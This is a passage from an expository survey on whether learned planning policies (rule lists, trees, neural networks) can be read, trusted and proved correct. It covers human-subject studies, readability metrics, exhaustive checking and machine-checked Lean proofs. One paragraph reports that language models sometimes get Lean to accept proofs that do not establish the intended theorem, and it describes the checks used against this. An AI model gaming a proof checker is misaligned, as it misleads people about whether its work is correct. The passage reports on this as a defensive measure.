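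The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the list and the set contained different rules. The set had 12 rules with an average of 3.2 conditions each. The list had 11 rules with an average of 8.5 conditions each, including the conditions of all the rules above. If the list's rules were about equally long, each had only about 1.4 printed conditions, so the list probably looked simpler than the set. The list also had no rules for two of the six diseases. Another reason for caution is that the researchers had designed the method that produced the set. Still, the students' mistakes suggest that order was a large part of the problem.

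In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) found a similar difficulty when they compared a rule list with a decision tree. They showed 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a rule list and a 31-node tree, both describing the same program for predicting diabetes. For one question, the students had to work out which lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. The answer was the first three, because no such patient gets past the third. Only 65% got this right, while 91% correctly answered the matching question about the tree.

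Over all five questions, the students did at least as well with the tree, although it was much larger than the list. A tree may be easier because every test that affects the answer is on the path the reader follows. The same students also compared a 15-node tree with an unordered set of rules for a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that order made the list harder, but only three questions were about the cart.

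Tables may be easier still for some tasks. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) found that people in a credit-scoring experiment were more accurate with decision tables than with the other formats, and preferred them. But *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an older study in which people preferred trees to tables for games. A table also needs a fixed set of attributes, while the number of possible facts in a blocks world grows with the number of blocks. Twenty blocks allow 380 facts of the form "x is on y" alone, and another block would add 40.

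### What slows people down

Lage and colleagues wrote their own unordered rules so they could change one feature at a time. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed a practice test and didn't take unusually long on any question. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was correct.

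The table gives the estimated effect of each feature on the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |
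| One more repetition of a condition | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |

Repetition had no statistically significant effect. Adding a new concept slowed people about as much as adding five or six lines. People were also slower when a concept was named and defined separately than when it was written out wherever it occurred, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

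The result about named concepts is probably a better guide to features that a reader meets only once, such as the count of "ready blocks" in the policy of Drexler and colleagues, than to predicates such as "well placed". Each named concept in the experiment appeared only twice in the rules, and its meaning was arbitrary. By contrast, "well placed" recurs throughout L2Plan's blocks-world list and describes something the reader cares about, and nobody could write it out for towers of every height. In a closer comparison, which Lage and colleagues mention, Schmid and colleagues (2016) found that recognisable intermediate predicates sometimes helped people work out a logic program's output faster.

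None of these features significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. In the experiments that varied the length of the rules, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high for "what if this changed?" questions as for predictions, even though the "what if" questions had yes-or-no answers and so should have been easier to guess. They also took 14 to 21 seconds longer.

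### People reading learned policies

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses the cart-pole task, in an experiment closer to reading a planning list. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results. Fifteen people each received a tree, an ordered list and a simplified neural network, all learned policies, and predicted the action each policy would take in five states. They rated the tree and the list as easier to interpret and use than the network, and finished the predictions faster with them. Participants who later saw the full network said they would have given up if they had been given it instead.

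The study tested its claims with ratings and times, so it doesn't establish how often people predicted the right action. The reported tests also compare the tree and the list with the network but not with each other.

Two more recent studies used the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* (2026) describes nearly the same experiment with 50 people. Participants used a decision tree to work out the action in each of four states, then rated how much they trusted the tree.

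The tree tests numbered features that a neural network computes from the screen. One of the questions in *ReShap* gives the values 6,187.522 for feature 2, 765.015 for feature 4 and 6,892.513 for feature 12. In Qian and Zhao's tree, the reader compares feature 12 with 14,173.283, then feature 4 with 2,304.729, and then feature 2 with 6,694.608. All three values are below the thresholds, so the answer is action 7. Anyone who can compare numbers can get this right without knowing whether a ghost is nearby. In Lipton's terms, the tree is simulatable but not decomposable. Both papers acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning.

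The two studies are probably not independent evidence. All four questions in *ReShap* use features 2, 4 and 12. Qian and Zhao's older tree tests those features, but the worked example for the newer tree in *ReShap* tests features 13, 7 and 11, so the 50 participants may have read Qian and Zhao's tree. Neither study asked people to trace the policy in another format, so even perfect scores wouldn't show that trees are easier to read than lists.

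### Measuring readability without people

Experiments with people are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used running time and code size to estimate how easy policies are to understand. They measured about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. They first rewrote the policies as plain code, because otherwise policies of the same type got almost the same values regardless of size. Trees were easier to follow than neural networks when judged by running time, but a small network could be easier to read than a tree when judged by code size.

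Kohler and colleagues support their measures by noting that the measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. But nobody read the 40,000 policies, and the earlier studies don't establish how well the measures work for planning. This matters more when a program uses such measures to simplify a policy. For example, Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, rerun a tree policy after each proposed edit and measure its performance and estimated readability. If the readability estimate is inaccurate, the final tree may be smaller but no easier for a person to use.

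Planning rules also make these measurements difficult. Kohler and colleagues note that if a policy contains loops whose length depends on the state, the size of its rewritten code will change from step to step. A planning rule contains such a loop implicitly, because the program has to look for objects that fit the rule's variables. With twenty blocks and two variables, it has 400 bindings to check. A person looking at a drawing of the towers doesn't check them all, since most of the blocks are obviously not on top. Running time could therefore greatly overstate a person's effort.

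Bashir and colleagues used a language model as the reader instead. Their method has three steps:

1. One copy of the model receives a program and explains it in everyday language.
2. A second copy checks the explanation for programming jargon, and asks for another one if it finds any.
3. A third copy rebuilds the program from the explanation alone.

The researchers then compare the behaviour of the two programs. They generate five rebuilt programs for each explanation and keep the best score. All the copies are GPT-4.

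They tested the method on 20 learned policies for a strategy game called MicroRTS, in which players gather resources, train units and fight. To make the policies harder to read, they added lines of code that had no effect. The last column of the table gives the scores for comparing each original with another policy picked at random from the same 20:

| | Original | 10 useless lines added | 23 useless lines added | Random other policy |
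| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same action | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 73.3% |
| Same match result | 84.0% | 70.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% |

The scores fell as the code got longer, as Bashir and colleagues had predicted. With 23 extra lines, the rebuilt policy was no closer to the original than a random one. The score of 94.5% should also be compared with that of a random policy, which chose the same action as the original almost three-quarters of the time, partly because many actions in the game just involve workers collecting resources.

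In these scripts, a unit keeps the first action it receives, so earlier instructions take precedence. In one example from the study, the original script trained workers before spending resources on anything else, while the rebuilt script allowed other purchases to come first. The two still behaved identically, because the player trains workers at the start of the game, when no other purchase is possible. A rebuilt program can therefore receive a full score even if the explanation has lost the order of priority.

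Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more or less knowledge than the program's intended readers. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might ignore the useless lines and give the longer programs a high score, though people would find them no easier to read.

### Trust and noticing mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) varied the size and visibility of a model for predicting house prices. According to Lage and colleagues, people in that experiment found it harder to predict the output of long models and of models whose workings they couldn't see. This is evidence that short, visible models help people predict output, but not that they help people catch errors. Someone can predict a model's output without being able to tell when it is wrong. For example, a person who traces a bad rule perfectly will arrive at the same bad action as the program.

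More explanation can also make people too trusting. Lage and colleagues cite Bussone and colleagues' 2015 study of medical decision support, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this but lowered trust. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), misleading explanations led experts to trust a flawed model. That kind of deception requires an explanation separate from the model, so a rule list that is itself the controller can't mislead people in the same way. A reader could still trust such a list just because it looks clear.

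Bastani and colleagues give an example of a readable model exposing a problem. Their diabetes tree rated some patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they had one of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician who looked at the tree said these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to lower their risk. This explanation fitted the records, in which patients over 50 with high cholesterol were at higher risk if they had no previous visits than if they had one.

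Most students in the same study also recognised a flaw in the cart-pole policy, whose action depends on the cart's position when it should not. But the researchers had asked them about this, so they already knew what to look for. An unprompted reader has to think of the right question first. In PG3's Miconic list, for example, a reader finds the problem only by asking how an empty lift reaches a passenger below it.

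### What carries over to planning lists

The various measures support different conclusions about a reader:

| Measure | What it can stand in for | What it doesn't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the output for one case | Tracing the rules by hand | Understanding the strategy |
| Describing when an output occurs | Seeing how the rules fit together | Predicting a whole run |
| Saying what happens if the case changes | Reasoning about similar states | Knowing what happens if a rule changes |
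| Time taken to answer correctly | Effort | How often people get it wrong |
| Ratings of trust or ease | Willingness to use the model | Understanding it |
| Running time and code size | Effort of tracing or reading | Whether anyone understands the code |
| A program rebuilt by a language model | Whether an explanation preserves the behaviour | Whether a person could follow the program |

The experiments with classifiers tested people on fixed attributes and a single decision. A reader can apply a diagnostic rule by checking one patient, but ruling out a planning rule requires comparing the state with the goal and making sure that no choice of objects fits the rule, so a reader who overlooks one block can get the wrong answer.

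Mistakes can also accumulate over a run. If a reader predicts each action correctly 97% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting every step of a five-step run right is about 86%. At 82% per step, it is about 37%. The per-step rates come from the Stanford students' true-or-false answers, so this is only an illustration. Some wrong predictions would do no harm, because a different move may be just as good.

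The students' difficulty with descriptions probably carries over to planning policies. "When does the lift go down?" is the same kind of question as "Which patients have depression?" Someone who answers it from the third rule of the Miconic list alone will leave out the two rules above it, just as the students left out earlier rules.

Some planning lists should be easier to understand than the diagnostic one. They can be very short, and the reader can often draw the state. Order also matters less when neighbouring rules have the same action. The last three rules of L2Plan's blocks-world list all move a misplaced block to the table, so a reader who mixes them up will still predict the right kind of move.

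### An experiment with planning rules

A direct test would show people the same policy in both formats. PG3's Spanner list is a good candidate because it has only three rules, and the order of the last two can decide whether the agent reaches its goal. The unordered version would have to include the conditions that the order implies. For the walking rule, the two versions could be:

```
ordered:    if the agent is at x, x links to y,
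            and a loose nut is at y
            then walk to y

unordered:  if the agent is at x, x links to y,
            a loose nut is at y,
            no usable spanner is at x,
            and the agent can't tighten a nut at x
            then walk to y
```

The pick-up rule would also need the condition that the agent can't tighten a nut at *x*. Both versions would then give the same action in every state if they used the same method for choosing between bindings.

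The unordered version is longer, so a difference in results could be due to length instead of order. A third version that keeps the ordered list but prints the implied conditions next to each rule would help to separate the two. If people did as well with this version as with the unordered one, the main difficulty would be working out the implied conditions.

Each participant should see only one version of a policy, since one version gives away the answers to another. The questions would cover the main uses of reading a policy:

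- **The next action.** In some states, only one printed condition would hold. In others, several would, for example when a spanner is at the agent's feet and a loose nut is at the next location. If the order causes trouble, readers of the plain list should do worse mainly in states of this second kind.
- **Failures.** Participants would say whether the program reaches its goal from a given start. In one problem, the next location could contain only a spanner, with the nuts further on. Every version would stop there, because no rule applies.
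- **The strategy.** Participants would describe in their own words when the agent walks on, as the Stanford students did for diseases.
- **Edits.** Participants would say what happens if someone deletes the pick-up rule. In the ordered list, the walking rule takes over and the agent leaves the spanner behind. In the unordered version, the agent stops at the spanner, because the walking rule still requires that none is there.

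The correct answer to the last question depends on the format, so researchers would have to score each version separately. They should also ask how confident people are in each answer, because an overall trust rating might not show whether one format makes people more confident in their wrong answers.

The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 65% of people answer a question correctly with one version and 91% with another, as in the arthritis example. About 40 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 80% and 90%, the study would need about 200 per version.

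Researchers could put the same questions to a language model. If it made mistakes on the same questions as people, and made more mistakes on the versions people found harder, it could help screen new policies before anyone recruits human readers. A model that answered everything correctly would be little use for predicting people's mistakes.

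## Whether a readable policy reaches its goals

Someone who understands the rules, their order and their vocabulary can work out the next action in any state. But whether the policy reaches its goal depends on the whole sequence of actions, which can be long. A blocks-world policy that Martín and Geffner learned took about 71 actions on average for problems with 25 blocks. A domain also has infinitely many problems, so nobody can trace every run. The reader needs either an argument that covers all the runs or, without one, some evidence that the policy reaches its goals.

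### Three ways to fail

*Learning General Policies From Examples* sets out what such an argument has to cover. Call a state *alive* if it is not a goal state but the goal is still within reach. A policy solves a problem exactly when it has three properties:

- It is *closed*: it offers an action in every alive state that it can get to. Otherwise a run can stop because no rule applies.
- It is *safe*: it never enters a dead end.
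- It is *acyclic*: no run goes on forever. In a problem with finitely many states, an endless run has to repeat a state, so it is a loop.

A run either goes on forever or ends in a goal state, a dead end, or an alive state where no rule applies, so it can fail to reach a goal in only three ways.

A run that enters a dead end also stops or loops later, which can mislead someone trying to repair the list. Under the altered Spanner list described earlier, the agent walks before picking up tools and stops in front of a nut with no spanner. No rule applies there, but adding one wouldn't help, because the agent made the goal unreachable when it left the spanner behind.

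### Two sensible rules that loop

Here is a toy list for the blocks world:

```
stack:    if on-table(x), clear(x), clear(y),
          and the goal contains on(x, y)
          then move-table-to-block(x, y)

unblock:  if on(x, y), clear(x), not on(y, z),
          and the goal contains on(y, z)
          then move-block-to-table(x, y)
```

Both rules make reasonable moves. The first puts a block where it belongs, and the second removes a block on top of one that still has to move.

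Suppose A, B and C are all on the table, and the goal is A on B, B on C, and C on the table. When several bindings fit, the program takes the first in alphabetical order.

| Step | State before the step | stack | unblock | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B and C on the table | applies to (A, B) and (B, C); (A, B) comes first | – | A onto B |
| 2 | A on B; B and C on the table | fails: B is not clear | applies: A is on B, which belongs on C | A to the table |
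| 3 | A, B and C on the table | as in step 1 | – | A onto B |

The program will move A back and forth forever. Swapping the rules doesn't help, because unblock doesn't apply when all the blocks are on the table. If the blocks are renamed so that the goal tower has A at the bottom and C at the top, the first binding is (B, A), and the program builds the tower from the bottom in two moves. A program that chose between the bindings at random would also reach the goal. It would make one wrong choice on average, and each wrong choice would waste two moves.

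To find the loop, a reader has to check whether one rule can undo what another has done. Stacking A on B too early creates the situation that the unblock rule is meant to remove.

Requiring y to be well placed in the first rule fixes this, since only B can then move first. But the list still fails if A starts on C and B is on the table. B can't go onto C because A is in the way. A can't go onto B because stack only moves blocks that are on the table. Unblock doesn't move A because C doesn't belong on another block. No rule applies, so the program stops before its first action.

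### A rule that depends on earlier actions

Martín and Geffner's learned list has a similar weak point. Its first rule checks which blocks are under the target but not their order, so it is safe only if other rules pick up the right blocks. Suppose the goal is a tower with D on C, C on B, and B on A, but the robot is holding D while C is on A and A is on B. C is above A and B in both the state and the goal, so the rule allows D to go onto C, even though the robot will have to take the tower apart again.

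The third rule avoids this mistake because it has the robot pick up D only if C is clear and well placed. As long as no other rule has the robot pick up D too early, the robot never holds D above a bad tower.

The effective condition doesn't reveal this kind of dependence. It adds the requirement that all earlier rules in the list fail in the same state, and the first rule has no earlier rules. If the robot were holding D in that state, the rule would act. The program avoids the mistake because it never reaches that state, and that depends on which rules acted at previous steps. To confirm this, a reader has to check every rule that can pick up a block.

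### Better examples, worse lists

Martín and Geffner tested how reliable their list was by running it on 1,000 random problems with five blocks, 1,000 with ten, 500 with 15 and 500 with 25. A run failed if no rule applied or if it took more than four actions per block. Four actions per block are enough to put every block on the table and then build all the towers.

The list failed on nine of the five-block problems. The researchers worked out the best plans for those nine, found 17 situations that the list had handled wrongly, and added them to the 1,086 training examples. They then learned a new list and tested it on new problems, and repeated this until a list made no mistakes. They report the results for six of the lists. Each column of the table is one list, labelled by its number of training examples:

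| Problem size | 1,086 | 1,103 | 1,139 | 1,194 | 1,282 | 1,288 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 blocks | 99.1% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 10 blocks | 99.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 97.2% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 15 blocks | 99.6% | 67.0% | 55.8% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 100.0% |
| 25 blocks | 99.0% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 87.6% | 69.4% | 100.0% |

When the 17 examples that the first list got wrong were added to the training set, the second list agreed with all 1,103 examples, including those 17, but coverage on 25-block problems fell from 99.0% to 38.4%. Martín and Geffner suggest that the added examples made the training set unbalanced, because they all came from unusually difficult cases. The learner also rebuilds the whole list each time, so a few examples can change which rules it picks and their order.

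The final list needed seven rounds of corrections. It also solved problems with 200 blocks.

A reader probably could not have ranked these lists by looking at them, because a list can be right nearly all the time and still fail on most problems. Martín and Geffner print only the first and the last, so nobody else can try ranking the ones in between. If every action has the same chance of being a fatal mistake, a 1.3% chance per action gives a success rate of about 40% over 71 actions, roughly what the second list achieved with 25 blocks. A chance of one in 7,000 gives 99%, like the first list. Someone who checked 50 actions of the worse list by hand would have about an even chance of finding nothing wrong.

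The fourth list also shows the risk of testing only on small problems. It solved every five-block problem but failed on about one in eight 25-block problems.

### Testing on larger problems

A policy that rarely fails can pass a small test. Martín and Geffner's first list failed on one in a hundred problems with 25 blocks. A list with that failure rate would pass a test of 30 problems, the number used for each PG3 list, about three times out of four. When Chen and colleagues tested MOOSE, two of the five rule sets for Logistics failed on just one of their 90 problems.

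The test problems also have to be different enough from the training problems. *Learning General Policies From Examples* includes a policy for Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches. The program learned this policy from a problem with one example plan. The policy solved all ten training problems but only 41.7% of 120 larger problems.

The policies for 13 other domains solved all of their larger test problems, but some did so only with extra search. When a policy permitted no next step, the program searched further ahead for a state that the rules did permit. The blocks-world policy, learned from problems with ten blocks, needed this search in some of the problems with 20 to 45 blocks, so its 100% score reflects both the rules and the search.

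### Checking every permitted run

If a list always gives exactly one action, one run from a given start shows whether the list solves that problem. Unordered rules often permit several actions, so a run may succeed only by luck. The same is true of an ordered list if the program can choose freely between bindings.

Drexler and colleagues built a tool that checks every run a policy permits. It starts from the initial state of a problem, adds every state that a permitted action leads to, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. The policy passes if every path through these states is finite and ends at the goal, so it has to succeed even if an opponent chooses among the permitted actions.

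If the policy fails, the tool returns either a loop or an *open state*, which is a non-goal state where the policy permits no action. For the toy list with stack and unblock, it would return the loop between the two states in the table if it treated every binding as permitted. The tool detects dead ends only indirectly, when they later lead to open states or loops, so the person or program repairing the policy still has to find the step that caused the failure.

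Drexler and colleagues used these counterexamples to guide a language model, which revised the policy and tried again. Delivery and Ferry took a single iteration each, while Floortile took 329. For most of the 15 domains, the final policy passed every check and test that the researchers could run. Three of the exceptions show how the kinds of evidence differ:

| Domain | Training problems, all runs checked | Validation problems solved, one run each | Larger test problems solved, one run each |
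| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floortile | 97 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Hiking | 95 of 95 | none available | 100 of 100 |
| Driverlog | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The Driverlog policy passed an exhaustive check on 100 problems and then failed on 40 of the larger test problems. The check covers only the problems it is given, which have to be small because the number of states grows quickly with problem size. The policy fails because its features can't tie each driver to the right destination. The validation problems were poorly suited to revealing this flaw because they had only one or two drivers, while the test problems had two to four. The training problems had as many drivers as the test problems, but much smaller maps.

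Floortile is the reverse case. The policy solved every test problem in a single run, but the tool couldn't prove that it solves three of the training problems. If the proofs failed because of permitted actions that the program happens not to choose, a different way of choosing among the permitted actions could make the policy fail.

### Proofs for problems of every size

Showing that a policy reaches its goal on problems of every size requires reasoning about the rules themselves. Sometimes their form alone rules out loops. *Learning General Policies From Examples* gives a policy for clearing everything off a particular block. Its two features are whether the robot is holding a block and the number *n* of blocks above the target.

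| Condition | Change |
| --- | --- |
| the robot holds nothing and *n* > 0 | it holds a block, and *n* goes down |
| the robot holds a block | it holds nothing, and *n* stays the same |

No rule increases *n*, so *n* can decrease only finitely many times. Every pick-up decreases it, so each run has finitely many pick-ups. The robot can put a block down only once between pick-ups, so every run ends. This argument doesn't depend on what *n* counts or how many blocks there are.

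If the second rule let *n* change freely, the robot could pick up a block and put it back on the same tower forever. In the researchers' notation, allowing this adds only the two characters "n?" to the rule.

The program in that work builds only policies that pass a test of this kind, so none of them can loop. It checks for early stopping and dead ends only on the training problems, so either could still happen on other problems.

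Hofmann and Geffner give complete proofs by hand that three of their learned policies are correct. For each, they show that the policy never enters a dead end, that it offers an action in every alive state, and that some quantity falls as it acts. The quantity can be a series of numbers compared like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only if the first stays the same. When an action has several possible outcomes, only one of them has to lower the quantity, provided that repeating the action eventually produces every outcome. One of the three policies, for reaching another island by a bridge that monkeys may be blocking, was learned from four training problems.

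The recipe also works on L2Plan's blocks-world list, assuming the goal gives the position of every block. Levine and Humphreys report only test results for this list.

- **Dead ends.** The blocks world has none, because the program can always put all the blocks on the table and start again.
- **A quantity that falls.** Count the misplaced blocks, and then the blocks that are not on the table. Rules 1 to 3 put a misplaced block in its final position, so the first number falls. Rules 4 to 6 move a misplaced block to the table, so the first number doesn't rise and the second falls. Only clear blocks move, so no move affects whether another block is well placed.
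- **An available action.** If any misplaced block is at the top of a tower of two or more, rule 6 applies. Otherwise, all those towers are correct, and every misplaced block is on the table by itself. Take one that belongs directly on a well-placed block. Nothing can be on that target, since any block there would be well placed too, and the goal can't put two blocks on the same one. Rule 2 therefore applies.

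The list therefore solves every such problem, regardless of the number of blocks. The proof applies to any starting state, so it still holds if someone knocks over a tower during a run, as long as nothing interferes after that.

It also shows how to repair the toy list that contains stack and unblock. Once y is required to be well placed, the list lacks only a rule for misplaced blocks that unblock does not move. Adding rule 6 of L2Plan's list at the bottom covers these blocks, and the proof then works the same way for the repaired list.

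In the original toy list, no quantity could fall at every step, because the program returned to the same state. Anyone attempting the proof would have failed at that point, and seeing why would have helped them find the missing condition.

### What MOOSE's theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove something about their learning method and not about any particular rule set. Their theorem establishes that a large enough set of training problems exists for MOOSE to learn rules that solve every test problem, under two conditions:

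- The goals are independent. If the program takes them in any order and uses any shortest plan for each, all of them hold at the end.
- There is a fixed limit on the length of the shortest plan for a single goal.

The second condition keeps the number of different cases finite, so a finite training set can include them all. The proof gives an upper limit on the number of training problems needed, and that limit grows very quickly. In the robot and cake domain, which has three action schemas and four predicates, the limit is about 130 billion problems for plans of at most four actions. A handful may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones, so it can't certify the rules MOOSE learned from a given set.

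The independence condition excludes the blocks world. If the program first puts A on B and then has to put B on C, it must take A off again. Chen and colleagues tried the one-goal-at-a-time method on 35 blocks-world problems from planning competitions, with the goals in random order, and it solved none. Across all the competition domains, it finished within the time and memory limits on 1,184 problems and solved 590 of them.

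MOOSE's test results don't consistently match the condition. In Logistics, the method solved all 58 problems that it finished, so the goals there may well be independent. But two of the five learned rule sets failed on a test problem, probably because their training sets were missing a case. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks, the method solved only 16 of 39 problems, but MOOSE's learned rules solved all the test problems.

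### Programs with machine-checked proofs

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5.6-Sol to write planning programs and proofs that the programs always work across whole domains. Both the programs and the proofs are in Lean, a programming language that can also express and prove theorems. Lean's kernel, a small trusted part of the system, checks every step of each proof.

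The method first uses an ordinary program to translate a description of the planning domain into Lean. The language model then turns a known strategy into a planning program and tests it on six small problems. Finally, the model has to prove that, for every initial state and goal that meet the domain's constraints, the program returns a plan whose actions are all possible and which achieves the goal.

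Language models sometimes get Lean to accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended result. Stein and colleagues therefore reject code that changes how Lean interprets later lines, and check that the theorem has exactly the required wording and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. At the end, they recheck the complete code from scratch.

The model produced valid proofs for 12 of 13 domains. The table gives the size of some of the programs and proofs, in definitions and lemmas written by the model:

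| Domain | Planning program | Proof | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferry | 7 | 7 | 12 minutes |
| Miconic | 7 | 27 | 25 minutes |
| Blocks world | 10 | 42 | 30 minutes |
| Spanner | 9 | 46 | 49 minutes |
| Rovers | 17 | 66 | 54 minutes |

Transport was the exception. Its program solved all the easy and medium test problems from a 2023 competition, but the model couldn't prove that the program always works. Earlier automatic proofs had covered only simple cases, such as Logistics with one vehicle. Experts had already proved by hand that strategies work for most of the 13 domains, but not for Rovers.

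Unlike an ordered rule list, each of these programs computes a whole plan from the initial state, so its proof doesn't cover a run in which something unexpected happens halfway through. Someone could write a rule list as a Lean program and try to prove the same kind of theorem about it, perhaps using the quantity from the L2Plan proof.

A machine-checked proof that a program reaches its goals removes the need to read the program, but someone still has to read the constraints, because they determine which problems the proof covers. For Spanner, Stein and colleagues require at least as many spanners as nuts, a one-way path without loops, and a goal of tightening every nut. All the nuts are at the far end. One of their example problems has two locations between the start and the nuts, each with a spanner. As explained earlier, PG3's printed list stops in a corridor like that, so the list cannot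 be proved to always work under these constraints. The result could be different if the constraints put a nut at every location. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether a Spanner list is correct because they have different corridors in mind.

### Repairs, and the comparison with neural networks

Explicit rules also make failures easier to diagnose. *Learning General Policies From Examples* describes 14 domains for which the program found no general policy. In 11 of them, the program could trace the failure to an example plan with a step that changed none of the available features, so no rule could describe that step. The researchers could conclude that the vocabulary was too weak and that more training wouldn't help.

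Neural network policies can't be checked as directly as rule lists, but a program can still check one exhaustively on a single small problem. A check like that of Drexler and colleagues requires only the actions the policy permits in each state, which the program can find by running the network. If the network always picks one action, one run of the policy from each starting state is enough. Hofmann and Geffner's 2024 statement that policies from deep learning can't be understood or shown to be correct is therefore too strong for a single small problem.

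The hard part of proving that a neural network policy reaches its goals is covering problems of every size. Each step in the proof for L2Plan's list used the condition or action of a printed rule. The same step for a neural network would be a claim about calculations with thousands or millions of weights, for inputs with any number of blocks. None of the proofs above covers such a policy. Stein and colleagues avoid the problem by using a neural network to write the program and the proof, but not in the finished planner.

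Some weaker guarantees are available for any policy, readable or not. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) describes its policies, which are Python programs written by a language model, as "provably sound". If a program chooses an impossible action, the surrounding code replaces it with a random possible one. The code returns a plan only if the run reaches the goal, so any plan it returns is valid, but it may never return one. A neural network, or a program that chose every action at random, would have the same guarantee inside that code.

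## Whether the list is the controller or only describes it

A proof about a rule list, or a careful trace of it, applies to a controller only if those rules choose the controller's actions. In L2Plan and PG3 they do. But researchers also print rules that imitate a neural network, rules that only select which neural network acts next, and programs that a language model wrote and described. What a reader can conclude is different in each case:

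| Role of the readable text | What reading can establish | What reading leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program runs the rules as printed | The action in any given state | Whether the actions reach the goal |
| The rules imitate a neural network that still does the acting | What the rules would do | What the network does where nobody has compared the two |
| The rules choose among neural skills, or test facts that a network detects | Which skill runs, given the facts | How the skill behaves, and whether the facts are right |
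| A language model wrote the program | What the code does | Why the model wrote it that way |

### Running the rules as printed

When the rule list is the whole controller, it contains every condition that can trigger an action. For example, no rule in L2Plan's blocks-world list mentions a particular block, so the program can't have a special routine for block 7. A block's name can matter only when the program chooses between bindings.

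The reader still needs to know the preconditions, how the program chooses a binding and what it does when no rule applies. L2Plan2's list, for example, is only part of its controller, because the planner FF sometimes takes over. The printed rules also have to match the ones in the software, and it is uncertain whether they do for PG3's Miconic list.

### Rules that imitate a neural network

To get readable rules from a neural network, a researcher can record its actions in many states and train a rule list or decision tree to choose the same ones. *Fidelity* is how often the two agree. Bastani and colleagues measure it on a set *X* of test states that played no part in the training. If *f* is the original controller and *T* the extracted tree, then

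fidelity = (number of states *x* in *X* with *T*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / (number of states in *X*).

One of their trees imitates a controller for the mountain-car problem, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The tree chose the same action as the controller in 81.3% of test states.

Even a much higher figure can be misleading about whole runs. If fidelity is 99% and disagreements are independent, the rules have only about a 37% chance of correctly predicting every action the network takes in a 100-step run (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Raising that chance to 95% would require fidelity of about 99.95%. At 81.3%, the chance of agreeing on even ten steps in a row is about one in eight.

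The rules probably go wrong in particular kinds of state, so their disagreements with the controller may well not be independent. If there are 100 disagreements across 100 runs of 100 steps each, fidelity is 99% however they are distributed. But the rules predict no run completely if each run contains one disagreement, and they predict 99 runs completely if all the disagreements are in the same run. Researchers should therefore also report how many whole runs match.

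Some wrong predictions are harmless, but a single one can decide whether a run succeeds. In the four-block problem from the start, it makes no difference whether C or D goes to the table first. But suppose a controller for the Spanner domain picks up the only spanner, walks 98 steps along the corridor and tightens the only nut. Its behavior is then described with two rules: tighten a nut if possible, and otherwise walk on. These rules agree with the controller at 99 of the 100 steps, but if they controlled the agent, it would leave the spanner behind and fail every time.

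The extracted rules can also change from one attempt to the next. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared the nodes of each pair. On average, 52% of the nodes matched with 2,000 samples for choosing each test, and 67% with 20,000. A test near the top of one tree may therefore be only one of several that fit the model's outputs about equally well, so a reader shouldn't assume that the model itself makes that test.

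One solution is to discard the network and use the extracted rules as the controller. Their fidelity to the network then no longer matters to the reader, although they may perform worse than the network did.

If the network is small enough, a person can instead derive the rules from its arithmetic. Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues (2019), in *ASNets*, did this for Triangle Tireworld, where a car can get a flat tyre on the way to its goal and only some places have a spare. Their usual network for this domain had 7,634 parameters. By penalising nonzero weights during training, they produced one with only eight. It gives the action of changing a tyre a score of 0, and its equations give each possible move one of four scores:

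| Where the move leads | Score |
| --- | --- |
| a place with a spare, next to another place with a spare | 15.1 |
| a place with a spare, but not next to another | 12.2 |
| a place without a spare, but next to one that has a spare | 10.1 |
| any other place | 7.2 |

If the car takes the highest-scoring action available, the network is equivalent to an ordered list of five rules, the last of which is to change the tyre. That rule needs no printed condition because the program reaches it only when the car can't move, which means it has a flat tyre.

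The word "spare" can still mislead. The network treats a place as having a spare if there is an action for changing a tyre there, and the program sets up those actions from the initial state. A place therefore keeps its high score after the car has used the spare there.

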